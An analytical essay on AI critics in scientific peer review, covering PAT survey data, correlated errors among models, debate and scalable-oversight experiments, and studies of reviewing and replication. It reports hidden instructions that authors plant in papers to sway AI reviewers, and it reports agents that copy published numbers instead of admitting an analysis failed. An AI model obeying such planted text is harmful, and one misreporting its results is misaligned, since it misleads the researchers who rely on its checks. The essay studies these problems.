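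Google and the conferences have published three different figures for how many STOC authors found PAT helpful. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff give 97%, but this covers only respondents who agreed to have their feedback published. *ICML Experimental Program using Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives 94% of participants, and later conference announcements repeat that number. Google's paper on PAT, the fullest account, reports that 92.7% of 124 respondents found it "very" or "mostly" helpful. This is the figure to use, because the paper states the sample size and which answers counted as helpful. The 94% probably describes the same group, since one or two respondents would account for the difference.

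The ICML survey drew 869 responses for about 4,500 papers, and 92.1% of respondents said they would use PAT again. The sources differ on how many found it helpful. Jayaram and colleagues' retrospective reports that 73.3% rated it "very" or "mostly" helpful, while Google's paper gives 90.7% of 733 respondents. The smaller sample can't explain the difference, because 90.7% of 733 is 665 people, more than the 637 who make up 73.3% of 869. Neither source explains the discrepancy, so the higher figure shouldn't be quoted alone.

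At ICML, 35.4% of respondents whose papers contained theory reported "significant theory gaps" that took more than an hour to fix. Even if all 869 respondents had written theory papers, that would be about 308 people, equivalent to 7% of the papers that PAT reviewed. The true share among all the papers could be higher, since authors who didn't answer may also have had gaps to fix. At STOC, where proofs are central, the figure was 11.6%.

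Spending an hour fixing a paper is better evidence that researchers acted on feedback than saying the feedback was helpful. So is running new experiments, which 31% of ICML respondents with experimental results did because of PAT. But authors judged for themselves whether a gap was real, so an author who spent two hours repairing a proof that was already correct would count as a success.

The published result from NeurIPS 2026 adds little. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues write in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 54.4% of respondents "reported an improvement in performance". They don't say how many people responded, or whether the tool or the papers had improved.

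All of these surveys select for satisfied users twice, when authors choose to use the tool and when they choose to answer. An earlier NeurIPS trial of an AI that checked papers against the submission checklist received 539 responses to a compulsory survey before use but only 78 to an optional one afterwards (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). The ICLR trial gives a rough idea of the resulting bias. In a separate survey of some of its referees, *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of their 51 respondents had revised a review, more than twice the rate among everyone who received feedback.

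### Why uptake does not measure under-reliance

Calculating an under-reliance rate requires knowing which of the critic's comments are correct. Suppose a critic makes 100 comments and authors act on 30 of them. The table shows three made-up cases in which this could happen.

| Correct comments | Correct comments acted on | Wrong comments acted on | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
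| 50 | 15 | 15 | 70% |
| 90 | 30 | 0 | 67% |

An uptake figure of 30% is consistent with both rows, even though the researchers judge every comment correctly in the first and do no better than chance in the second.

Uptake does set a minimum for the under-reliance rate if the critic's precision is known. If a share p of comments is correct and people act on a share u of all comments, the under-reliance rate is at least 1 − u/p. For example, if 80% of the suggestions at ICLR were correct, referees ignored more than three-quarters of the correct ones. That would not show that the referees made a mistake, because a suggestion to add an example can be sound and still not be worth a referee's time. A useful measure would count only the correct comments that matter.

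Researchers can also change a paper in response to criticism they reject. The ICML announcement advised authors who disagreed with a suggestion to consider adding a justification to the paper anyway, because a referee could raise the same point.

To measure under-reliance properly, specialists would have to judge whether each flag was right and then check what the author did about it. PAT's privacy rules make this hard. Google deletes its copies of the feedback, so researchers would have to ask authors to share theirs. But without these rules, fewer authors might submit unpublished work.

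### Reasons for ignoring good criticism

**Effort and timing** are the best-supported explanations. Referees who submitted their ICLR reviews well before the deadline were more likely to revise them than those who submitted near or after it. Early submitters may just be more diligent, but referees gave Chen and colleagues similar explanations. In their survey, 78% had considered revising and only 57% did. One blamed laziness, and another said he wouldn't go back to a review once he had finished it. Both had received the AI's comments after they thought the job was done.

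**Too many minor points** can make researchers overlook an important one. Among ICLR referees who revised their reviews, those who received fewer suggestions adopted a larger share of them. But poor reviews attract more suggestions, and the referees who write them may be less willing to improve them, which could also explain the difference. At AAAI-26, nitpicking and excessive length were among the five most common complaints in written comments about the AI reviews. These complaints show that long lists annoy people, but not that anyone overlooked a serious error because of them.

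**Earlier false alarms** should make people less willing to believe the next flag, as research on algorithm aversion would predict. The field evidence for this is thin, because PAT reviewed each paper only once and the pilots couldn't track how authors responded after a series of bad flags. Authors did complain about errors, and Google responded by adding better search and fact-checking, according to Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*. But nearly all of the STOC respondents would use PAT again, although only 56% of them considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. People who have to find errors before a deadline may tolerate many false alarms, and people who don't tolerate them may not have answered the survey.

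**Reputation and authority** could matter because accepting a criticism means admitting a mistake. Some of the nine referees whom Chen and colleagues interviewed resented being second-guessed, and one complained that the AI was "like a critic". In the survey, more experienced referees were less likely to revise their reviews. They may have been protecting their status, or they may have written better reviews that needed fewer changes. This evidence concerns referees, not authors, and the AI's suggestions were mostly about the wording of the reviews. An author who receives private feedback before submission has less to lose, since she can fix the error before anyone else sees it.

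**Distrust of AI** is common, but how often it leads people to reject correct criticism is unclear. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 referees did not support official AI-generated reviews. A referee can oppose such reviews on principle and still fix an error that an AI points out. Among the referees Chen and colleagues surveyed, attitudes to AI did not predict who revised, though a sample of 51 could easily miss a moderate effect. The preprint experiment also gives no sign that unsolicited criticism discourages authors from using AI. Among authors who had previously made little use of language models, the estimated share of AI-written text in later abstracts was 15.0% for those sent a critique and 14.2% for the rest.

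## What happens when a field relies on the same few AI critics?

If most authors, referees and journals in a field rely on the same AI critic, the same kinds of error get past all of them, so repeated checks catch less than people expect.

Suppose three reviewers each miss a serious flaw 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If the reviewers are copies of one program that always gives the same answer, the chance is still 40%, because the second and third reviews catch nothing that the first missed.

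Real critics are somewhere in between. Suppose every available critic misses the same 30% of flaws, and each independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each critic still misses 40% overall, but three of them together miss just over 30%, and adding more critics cannot bring the figure below 30%. Mistakes that tend to occur together are called correlated errors.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

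Using models from several companies would solve the problem if the models made different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this using 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the team used a measure that corrects for this. A simpler version is

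k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. The team's own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

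Goel and colleagues compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this gap may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting, which would affect people too.

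Later studies have estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If n models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent. But the test counted whatever most of 100 people had chosen as correct, so a mistake that most people make could never count as an error.

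Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between models from the same company.

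A panel can be more accurate than another even if its errors are more correlated. In the same study, a majority vote of these three models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more independent panel of eleven models that included weaker ones. The important measure for a field is how many errors get past all of its checks, and a few accurate critics with similar weaknesses can let through fewer than many poor critics with different ones.

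None of these studies tested models on finding errors in papers, a task on which critics clearly differ. Recall varied widely between models in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, and Litvak's systems together found many more errors than the best one did alone. However, critics with different recall can still miss the same errors, because a poor critic may find only errors that a good one also finds. Mueller's panel of up to eight models still missed at least a third of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, as one would expect if the models tended to miss the same problems.

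Correlated errors are a particular concern when AI also helps write the papers. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark that answer as correct. An AI critic could accept a false step in a proof because it would have written the same step.

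### Do AI reviews resemble one another?

Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026, using all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review. A detection program had labelled 21% of these reviews as fully AI-generated. They also chose 60 papers at random and had GPT and Claude models write new reviews of them. A separate program converted each review into a list of numbers, so that reviews with similar topics and wording have similar numbers. In the table, higher figures mean more similar reviews.

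| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Of the same paper (60 papers) | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Of different papers, by GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Of different papers, by Claude | 0.470 | 0.553 |
| Of different papers, submitted to ICLR | 0.467 | 0.486 |

In the last row, the human figure includes reviews that people wrote with AI help.

Two good reviewers who notice the same fatal flaw in a paper will write similar things, so similar reviews of one paper are not necessarily a bad sign. Similarity is more worrying across different papers, because it suggests generic criticism. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in under 1%.

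The difference was much smaller among the reviews that referees submitted. One likely reason is that the 60-paper experiment used a single reviewing prompt, while referees who use AI each write their own. A conference that ran one official AI reviewer on every paper would more closely resemble the experiment. The study measured only what the reviews discussed, so it can't show whether AI reviewers miss the same errors.

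### Raising the score without changing the science

Baumann and colleagues then tested whether authors could get better AI scores just by having a model rewrite their papers. They gave a model each paper's source file and AI review, and asked it for a revised version. The model ran no new experiments, and nobody checked its changes. The team tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on the 60 papers. On average, rewriting raised the score by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and cost about $0.25 per paper.

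Most of the changes were stylistic, such as adding cautious words like "may" and emphatic ones like "robust". The more substantial edits mostly added interpretations that the experiments did not support. Clearer writing could account for part of the 0.45-point increase, which is modest. But the method is cheap and breaks no current conference rule, so every author could use it. The rewritten papers also became more similar to one another.

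AI verdicts can also change a lot even when the paper stays the same. *No. 034* (Torres, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim in which four models reviewed 200 published papers. Adding one sentence to the prompt, stating that the authors had already revised the manuscript once, raised the acceptance rate from 4% to 18%. The papers were identical in both conditions, though it is reasonable to expect more of a revised paper.

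Almost all of this increase came from one model. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 15.5% of the papers without the sentence and 68.5% with it. If each model judged each paper once under each condition, Gemini made about 31 of the 32 acceptances without the sentence and 137 of the 144 with it. The other three models rejected nearly everything in both conditions. So the effect on a field would depend heavily on which model its journals used.

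In other tests, some AI reviewers accepted almost everything. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly all of 137 manuscripts from a conference that accepted under 25% of its submissions. The 137 may have been better than the average submission, but that is unlikely to explain such a high rate. Human referees also range from harsh to lenient, but an editor can balance one against another. If every journal uses the same model and prompt, their decisions will all be biased in the same direction.

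Some authors try to manipulate AI reviewers more directly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that hidden instructions to AI reviewers have appeared in published papers. Most conferences forbid these instructions and reject papers in which they find them. Baumann and colleagues point out that a trick that works on a widely used AI reviewer works wherever people use that reviewer, unlike a trick that works on one human referee, which usually won't work on the next.

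### Rejection everywhere

A shared critic can also raise the same mistaken objection at every journal. Today, an author whose paper is wrongly rejected can submit it elsewhere and hope for a referee with a different opinion, but resubmitting is less likely to help if the next journal uses the same critic.

Kim and colleagues simulated something similar in hiring. Each of 20 firms used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm were presumably unsuitable, but applying to 20 firms still gave applicants far fewer than 20 separate chances.

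Relying on the same few AI critics matters most for unusual work. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder, who oversees reviews for NeurIPS, argues that the randomness of human reviewing gives very different ideas a real chance of acceptance. He thinks current models judge technical soundness better than the average conference review, but that even with more capable models, relying on a few of them would still mean judging everyone's work by the same tastes.

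*LLM-REVal* (2025) suggests that AI reviewers may give lower scores to papers that mainly expose failures, risks or limitations, even when experts had scored them about as highly as papers proposing new methods. If many journals used reviewers with this bias, researchers would have less reason to look for problems in each other's work.

### When authors fix what the critic finds

Suppose authors run an AI critic before submitting and fix most of what it finds, and the journal then runs the same critic. The critic can't detect most of the remaining errors, so the journal learns much less from a report with no flags than it did before authors used the critic.

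In a made-up example, 1,000 of 10,000 papers contain one error each. The critic always detects 700 of these errors, never detects the other 300 and raises no false alarms. If authors use it and fix 90% of the errors it reports, 370 errors remain: 70 that it can detect and 300 that it can't.

| | Authors don't use the critic | Authors use the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted papers with an error | 1,000 (10%) | 370 (3.7%) |
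| Errors the journal's check flags | 700 | 70 |
| Recall of the journal's check | 70% | 19% |
| Share of unflagged papers that contain an error | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Authors who use the critic remove 630 errors before submission, which makes the papers much better. But the journal's check then reduces the chance of an error in an unflagged paper only from 3.7% to 3.0%. An editor who still believed that the critic finds 70% of errors would estimate that chance at about 1.1%, and so might ask referees to check less carefully.

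In practice, a second check by the same critic would find some errors that the first missed, because models often miss errors on one run that they find on another. A critic with different weaknesses might find even more. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites research showing that averaging evaluators' scores doesn't remove an error common to all of them, and that the scores don't reveal it. Comparing critics' reports will therefore not reveal an error that they all miss.

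This kind of selection may explain part of the recent fall in reported errors in new mathematics papers, but direct evidence is lacking.

### Will referees lose the skill of checking?

A referee who lets AI do most of the checking may get worse at checking without it. The clearest direct evidence of this kind of loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

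The doctors were experienced, so the result suggests that even experts can do worse without a tool they are used to. But the study was not a randomized experiment, and changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The doctors may also have become less attentive without losing any ability, in which case they might recover quickly once the AI was gone. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also very different from finding a gap in a proof.

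There seems to be no comparable evidence for scientists. The experiments on code review and on reproducing economics papers tested people while they had AI help, so they can't show whether people later get worse at working alone. The online fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study got better at working without AI, apparently through practice. A proper test would give referees papers with planted errors, let a randomly chosen half use an AI critic for a year, and then test everyone again without it.

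Early-career researchers may be more at risk than experienced referees. Verma notes that they do much of the reviewing. Some of them presumably learn to find errors by refereeing, and they may never learn if AI takes over that work. A field could then become worse at checking even if no individual had lost any ability.

This would matter less if AI critics became so reliable that nobody needed to check their reports. Until then, someone has to decide whether a reported error is real, and that often takes the same skill as finding it. If few people in a field had that skill, the field would have trouble noticing when its AI critics were wrong.

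### Is human review any better?

Human review is also unreliable. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that, in experiments at NeurIPS, different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) cites several controlled experiments in which flawed papers often got past human referees, and King and Worthington list bias, delay and lack of expertise among peer review's other faults. AI critics should therefore be compared with the reviewers a field has now, who are often few and short of time.

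Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors are spread across people with different expertise and partly cancel out, while AI errors are correlated. This is a good argument against replacing several referees with one AI reviewer of similar quality, but it is weaker when the AI is much more accurate. Human errors also aren't fully independent, because referees in the same field often have similar training and make the same assumptions.

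The opening example shows how much accuracy matters. In the 2008 medical experiment, the average referee found 27% of the planted errors. Three referees that good would all miss a given error 39% of the time even if their mistakes were independent, almost the same as the 40% for three copies of the critic in the example. A critic that missed only 10% of errors would do far better than the three referees, even if every journal in the field used it.

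A field can also use both referees and an AI critic. If the critic misses 40% of errors and its mistakes are independent of the referees', only about 16% of errors would get past all of them. But if the referees rely on the critic and search less, so that each finds only 10% of errors, about 29% would get past everyone. That is still better than the 39% for referees alone, but among the errors the critic can't detect, the share that referees miss would rise from 39% to 73%. If authors have already used the same critic, most of the errors left in their papers will be ones it can't detect.

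## Does critic-model research carry over to science?

In laboratory studies, AI critics help people find more errors in AI output. This benefit may not carry over to science, because the studies relied on several conditions that often don't hold when a scientist checks a paper. The table compares the conditions in the CriticGPT study by McAleese and colleagues with those of an author who runs a critic on her own draft.

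| | CriticGPT study | Author checking her own draft |
|---|---|---|
| Are the errors known? | Yes, contractors had planted them or already noticed them | No |
| Who judges the criticism? | Hired programmers | The author |
| Who produced the work? | ChatGPT | A person, perhaps with AI help |
| What does a false alarm cost? | Some of a contractor's time, and perhaps one bad training label | Up to weeks of needless work, or a weaker version of a correct result |
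| What did the critic's training reward? | Critiques that contractors rated highly, usually with a description of the bug in front of them | She usually doesn't know |

### Checking the assumptions

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because they expected contractors to have trouble judging critiques that made obscure claims. An author has no description of a known bug to check a flag against, so the laboratory results probably overstate how well she can tell good flags from bad ones. Recchia and colleagues, who built the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, add that most oversight experiments score only whether the judge reaches the right verdict, not whether she identifies the real flaw. An author needs to know what the flaw is before she can repair it.

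An expert can dismiss false alarms that would fool a hired reviewer who doesn't know the software library, but she also has less to learn from the critic. Still, several of the scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* credited the AI with checking a paper's code and finding discrepancies. One thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI was better only at checking the code.

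An author also has a stake in how their work is judged. Contractors in the CriticGPT study usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, even though they had far less to lose than a researcher defending years of work.

Critic models in laboratory studies read AI-written work, but this seems to be the smaller difference from science, since later critics have found many errors in proofs and papers written by people. The bigger difference is that a short program contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge it, while a paper reports on work done elsewhere. If a technician swapped two samples, the paper may contain no sign of it.

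False alarms do more harm in science than in model training. When a company collects thousands of ratings to train a model, random mistakes partly cancel out. McAleese and colleagues worry more about new biases that critics could introduce, because these don't cancel. But if an author weakens a correct theorem because of a false alarm, even a random mistake does lasting harm, since it isn't averaged with others.

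The last assumption, that the critic has no reason to persuade, was doubtful even in the laboratory. CriticGPT's training rewarded critiques that contractors liked, and people can like a wrong critique. In experiments on "consultancy", one model argues for an answer and a judge questions it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges do worse in consultancy than when two models argue opposite sides, if the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the judges were people, many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A critic that elaborates on a false alarm when the author questions it could have the same effect without any instruction to mislead.

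### The AI Replication Games

The closest direct test of the inference is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which teams at events called the AI Replication Games checked published social science with or without ChatGPT. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) first reported the results in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. The figures below are from the final version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, which appeared in June 2026. A "major" error is one that could affect the claims the team was testing, such as a mistake in a key variable.

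| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 (94%) | 32 (91%) | 13 (37%) |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The human-only teams found 56 major errors in total. The AI-assisted teams found 26, although there were two more of these teams. After adjusting for differences between the teams, the researchers estimate that AI assistance led each team to find about one fewer major error, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7.

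The evidence of harm is weaker for missed errors. AI-assisted teams missed four percentage points more of the known errors in their papers than human-only teams did, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Every kind of team struggled, and the average team missed 85% of the known errors. AI assistance also didn't lead teams to report significantly more false errors.

The AI-assisted teams that sent more prompts tended to find more errors, though the sample was small and the difference was not significant. If deference to ChatGPT caused the shortfall, one might expect the opposite, but perhaps the heavy users worked harder. In focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped things up, but the times in the table don't show a speedup.

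### Why did CriticGPT help when ChatGPT didn't?

In the CriticGPT study, contractors who used the critic wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. CriticGPT's special training can't fully explain the difference, because ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did.

The way people received the help is a more likely explanation. The contractors started with a finished critique on the screen and could delete or edit it. The AI-assisted teams had a chatbot and a one-hour training session, and had to work out what to ask. A researcher who doesn't suspect a faulty merge may never ask ChatGPT about it.

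The errors were also different. CriticGPT read short programs, and McAleese and colleagues say they did not investigate bugs spread over many lines. The teams in the Games had an article, its data and a folder of scripts. Some errors were contradictions between the article and the code, such as control variables that differed between the two, which nobody could find by reading the code alone.

Another difference is that the contractors often lacked the knowledge a task required, while the teams consisted of graduate students, postdocs, professors and other researchers. A critic can help more when a person would find few errors alone. The two results are therefore compatible, but the Games are strong evidence against the general claim that giving an AI to people who check research will help them find more errors.

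### Would newer models change the result?

The Games ran from February to November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. There seems to be no published later round with newer models, so we don't know whether AI-assisted teams would still find fewer major errors, though newer studies cover parts of the question.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, randomly assigned five evaluators to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social science papers, with or without a coding agent running GPT-5.4. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it. Five of the 25 sessions without it hit the three-hour limit, compared with none of the 25 with it. So the newer agent saved time, unlike ChatGPT in the Games. But all five evaluators were co-authors of the study, and it did not measure how many errors they found.

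The agent completed 19 of its 25 sessions without human help. A study that measures only speed can't show whether a researcher used the time saved to look for errors or finished the job without reading the code.

AI working alone has also improved at reproducing results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced every tested result in 78% of the papers, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, did so in 36%. These papers were different from those in the Games, but in both studies people had first confirmed that the results were reproducible, except for ten tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues included as a test. The 37% success rate of the AI-led teams is therefore a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

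The ten exceptions were tasks that nobody could reproduce because data or code was missing. Both agents recognized all ten when they had only the data and code. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code recognized only 63% and Codex 90%, because they tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the analysis couldn't run. Ten tasks is a small sample, but this is a serious failing in a checker, whose job is to notice when a published number can't be reproduced.

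*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) responds to the AI-led teams' poor results with a system that writes analysis code, runs it, and revises it until the output matches the published results. This will expose errors that stop the code from running or make its results differ from the paper's. But like any comparison with published numbers, it will miss the faulty merge in the household example. Worse, if the AI's first attempt gives the correct average of 300 instead of the published 350, the system will treat the difference as an error and revise the correct analysis.

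### How debate works

In all the studies so far, the person hears from one AI. Debate adds a second model that answers the first before a person judges. Suppose a critic claims that a merge duplicates households because some villages appear twice in the second file. A defender replies that line 12 of the script removes repeated villages. The critic answers that line 12 removes only identical rows, and that the two rows for West have different survey dates. The judge can then decide by reading line 12 and looking at two rows, without reviewing the whole script.

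Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The method depends on truthful arguments having an advantage over false ones when each side can attack the other. Experiments have had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text they could not fully read. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. But in a 2024 study, judges who could see all the material did not consistently do better with debate than on their own.

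Two recent experiments with human judges, both comparing debate with a single adviser, are more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues asked non-experts to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers.

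| | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The COVID-19 result is better evidence than the 16-point gain in the last row, because both COVID-19 groups started at about the same level. The people who gained 16 points started below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points if the debate had merely confused them into guessing. Their final score was also only nine points above that of the people who heard a single adviser. Judging from the percentages, each group probably had between 80 and 100 people, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

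Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several people with a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting did not significantly help AI judges. The effect of debate on a single AI judge varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

### When does a critic help the judge?

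*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a form of debate closer to scientific criticism. One model writes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions.

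The researchers identify two conditions for debate to succeed. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the criticism as a claim to check rather than defer to it. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also treated the critic's opinion as testimony, and checked solutions much less often once it had that opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the judges were not people.

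A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This helps anyone who uses an AI critic, since one report takes less work than a debate.

Having models cooperate can also work better than having them debate, at least for weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two adviser models tried to resolve their differences step by step. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge models, but did 2.8% to 3.7% worse than debate with stronger judges. The figures come from only one pair of advisers, so the pattern may not be general.

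### Is an author's rebuttal a debate?

Peer review looks like a debate, since referees criticize a paper, the author replies, and an editor decides. If further rounds of argument add nothing, one might conclude that journals could skip the author's reply.

An author's rebuttal can be more useful in peer review than rebuttals were in the coding and logic experiments. In those experiments, the judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution, so a rebuttal brought no new evidence. An author often knows things that the referee and editor don't, such as how she calibrated an instrument, and she can run a new experiment to answer an objection. Peer review is closer to the experiments in which debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, where debate did help. The referee can also check whether the new evidence answers the objection.

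The roles of critic and judge are less separate in peer review than in debate, though, because the referee who criticizes a paper usually also recommends whether to accept it. The author can rarely argue that her own paper is wrong without harming her own interests, while the critic in the coding experiments was free to agree with the solution.

A private AI critique differs more from the debate experiments, because the author is both defender and judge, and nobody else reads the exchange. She could ask a second model to defend her paper against the first, which would be closer to the experiments, but she would still have an interest in the outcome. If she wants the paper to be right, she may accept weak arguments from the defender, and if she is anxious about publishing an error, she may accept weak arguments from the critic. The debate experiments with human judges don't address this, because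 the judges had no work of their own at stake.

### Criticism that the researcher cannot check

The hardest case is a critique that the researcher can't judge. Suppose a biologist's AI critic reports that her statistical model gives misleading results for data that are dependent in the way hers are, and supports the claim with 20 pages of mathematics that neither she nor anyone in her laboratory can follow. She may abandon a true result if she accepts the criticism, or publish a false one if she rejects it.

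There is a good argument that scalable oversight was meant to solve this problem, but the critic has a different role here. In the CriticGPT study, the critic helped people assess an AI's work. Here, the critic's report is itself the AI work that the biologist has to assess, and the biologist needs help assessing it.

The experiments so far are only partly reassuring. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people without specialist knowledge who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In one study, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In another, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Extra guidance from the model on how to do the research gave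 no overall advantage.

The team also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Part of that improvement may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it gives the biologist no way to judge the 20 pages. But some of what she knows will never be in a model's training data, such as a change in how her laboratory handled samples in March.

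Deferring to a critic may be a researcher's best option when she can't properly check its flags. Suppose, hypothetically, that a critic raises 100 such flags, 75 of them are right, and her own hunches about them are right 60% of the time. She would make the right decision 75 times by accepting every flag, but only 60 times by following her hunches. In general, a person should override a critic only when she can tell its good flags from its bad ones. In practice, though, she wouldn't know what share of these flags are right. Testers measure precision on flags that experts were able to check, and the critic could be much less reliable on flags that nobody could check.

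### What science has that most oversight experiments lack

The best reply to this argument is that a scientist often doesn't need to follow the critic's reasoning, because she can test its conclusion. The biologist could simulate a thousand datasets with the same dependence and no real effect, run her analysis on each, and count how often it reports an effect. If she set the analysis to give a false positive 5% of the time and it does so 30% of the time, the critic is right about the problem, even if its mathematics is flawed. A chemist can repeat a reaction without the suspected contaminant. A mathematician can ask for a proof in Lean that a lemma is false.

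In most oversight experiments, the judge has to decide by reading arguments, but McAleese and colleagues let contractors run code, and Recchia and colleagues' study included online research. That research raised confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, so access to outside evidence isn't enough. The simulation is a better check because the biologist says in advance which result would count against the critic, while someone searching the web can keep going until she finds a page that supports the critic.

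This reply applies to only part of science. The biologist has to understand the criticism well enough to design the simulation, and if she asks the critic to design it, she depends on the critic again. Replicating a clinical trial can take years, and nobody can rerun a financial crisis. AI makes computational replication easier, but the agents that copied published numbers when they could see the paper did not provide an independent check.

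Some criticism, such as "your measure doesn't capture intelligence", may also have no decisive test. A researcher could probably have checked most of the quickly testable kinds without help from oversight research. Neither field yet has a method shown to work for criticism that is both beyond the researcher's understanding and hard to test.

### What critic research predicted

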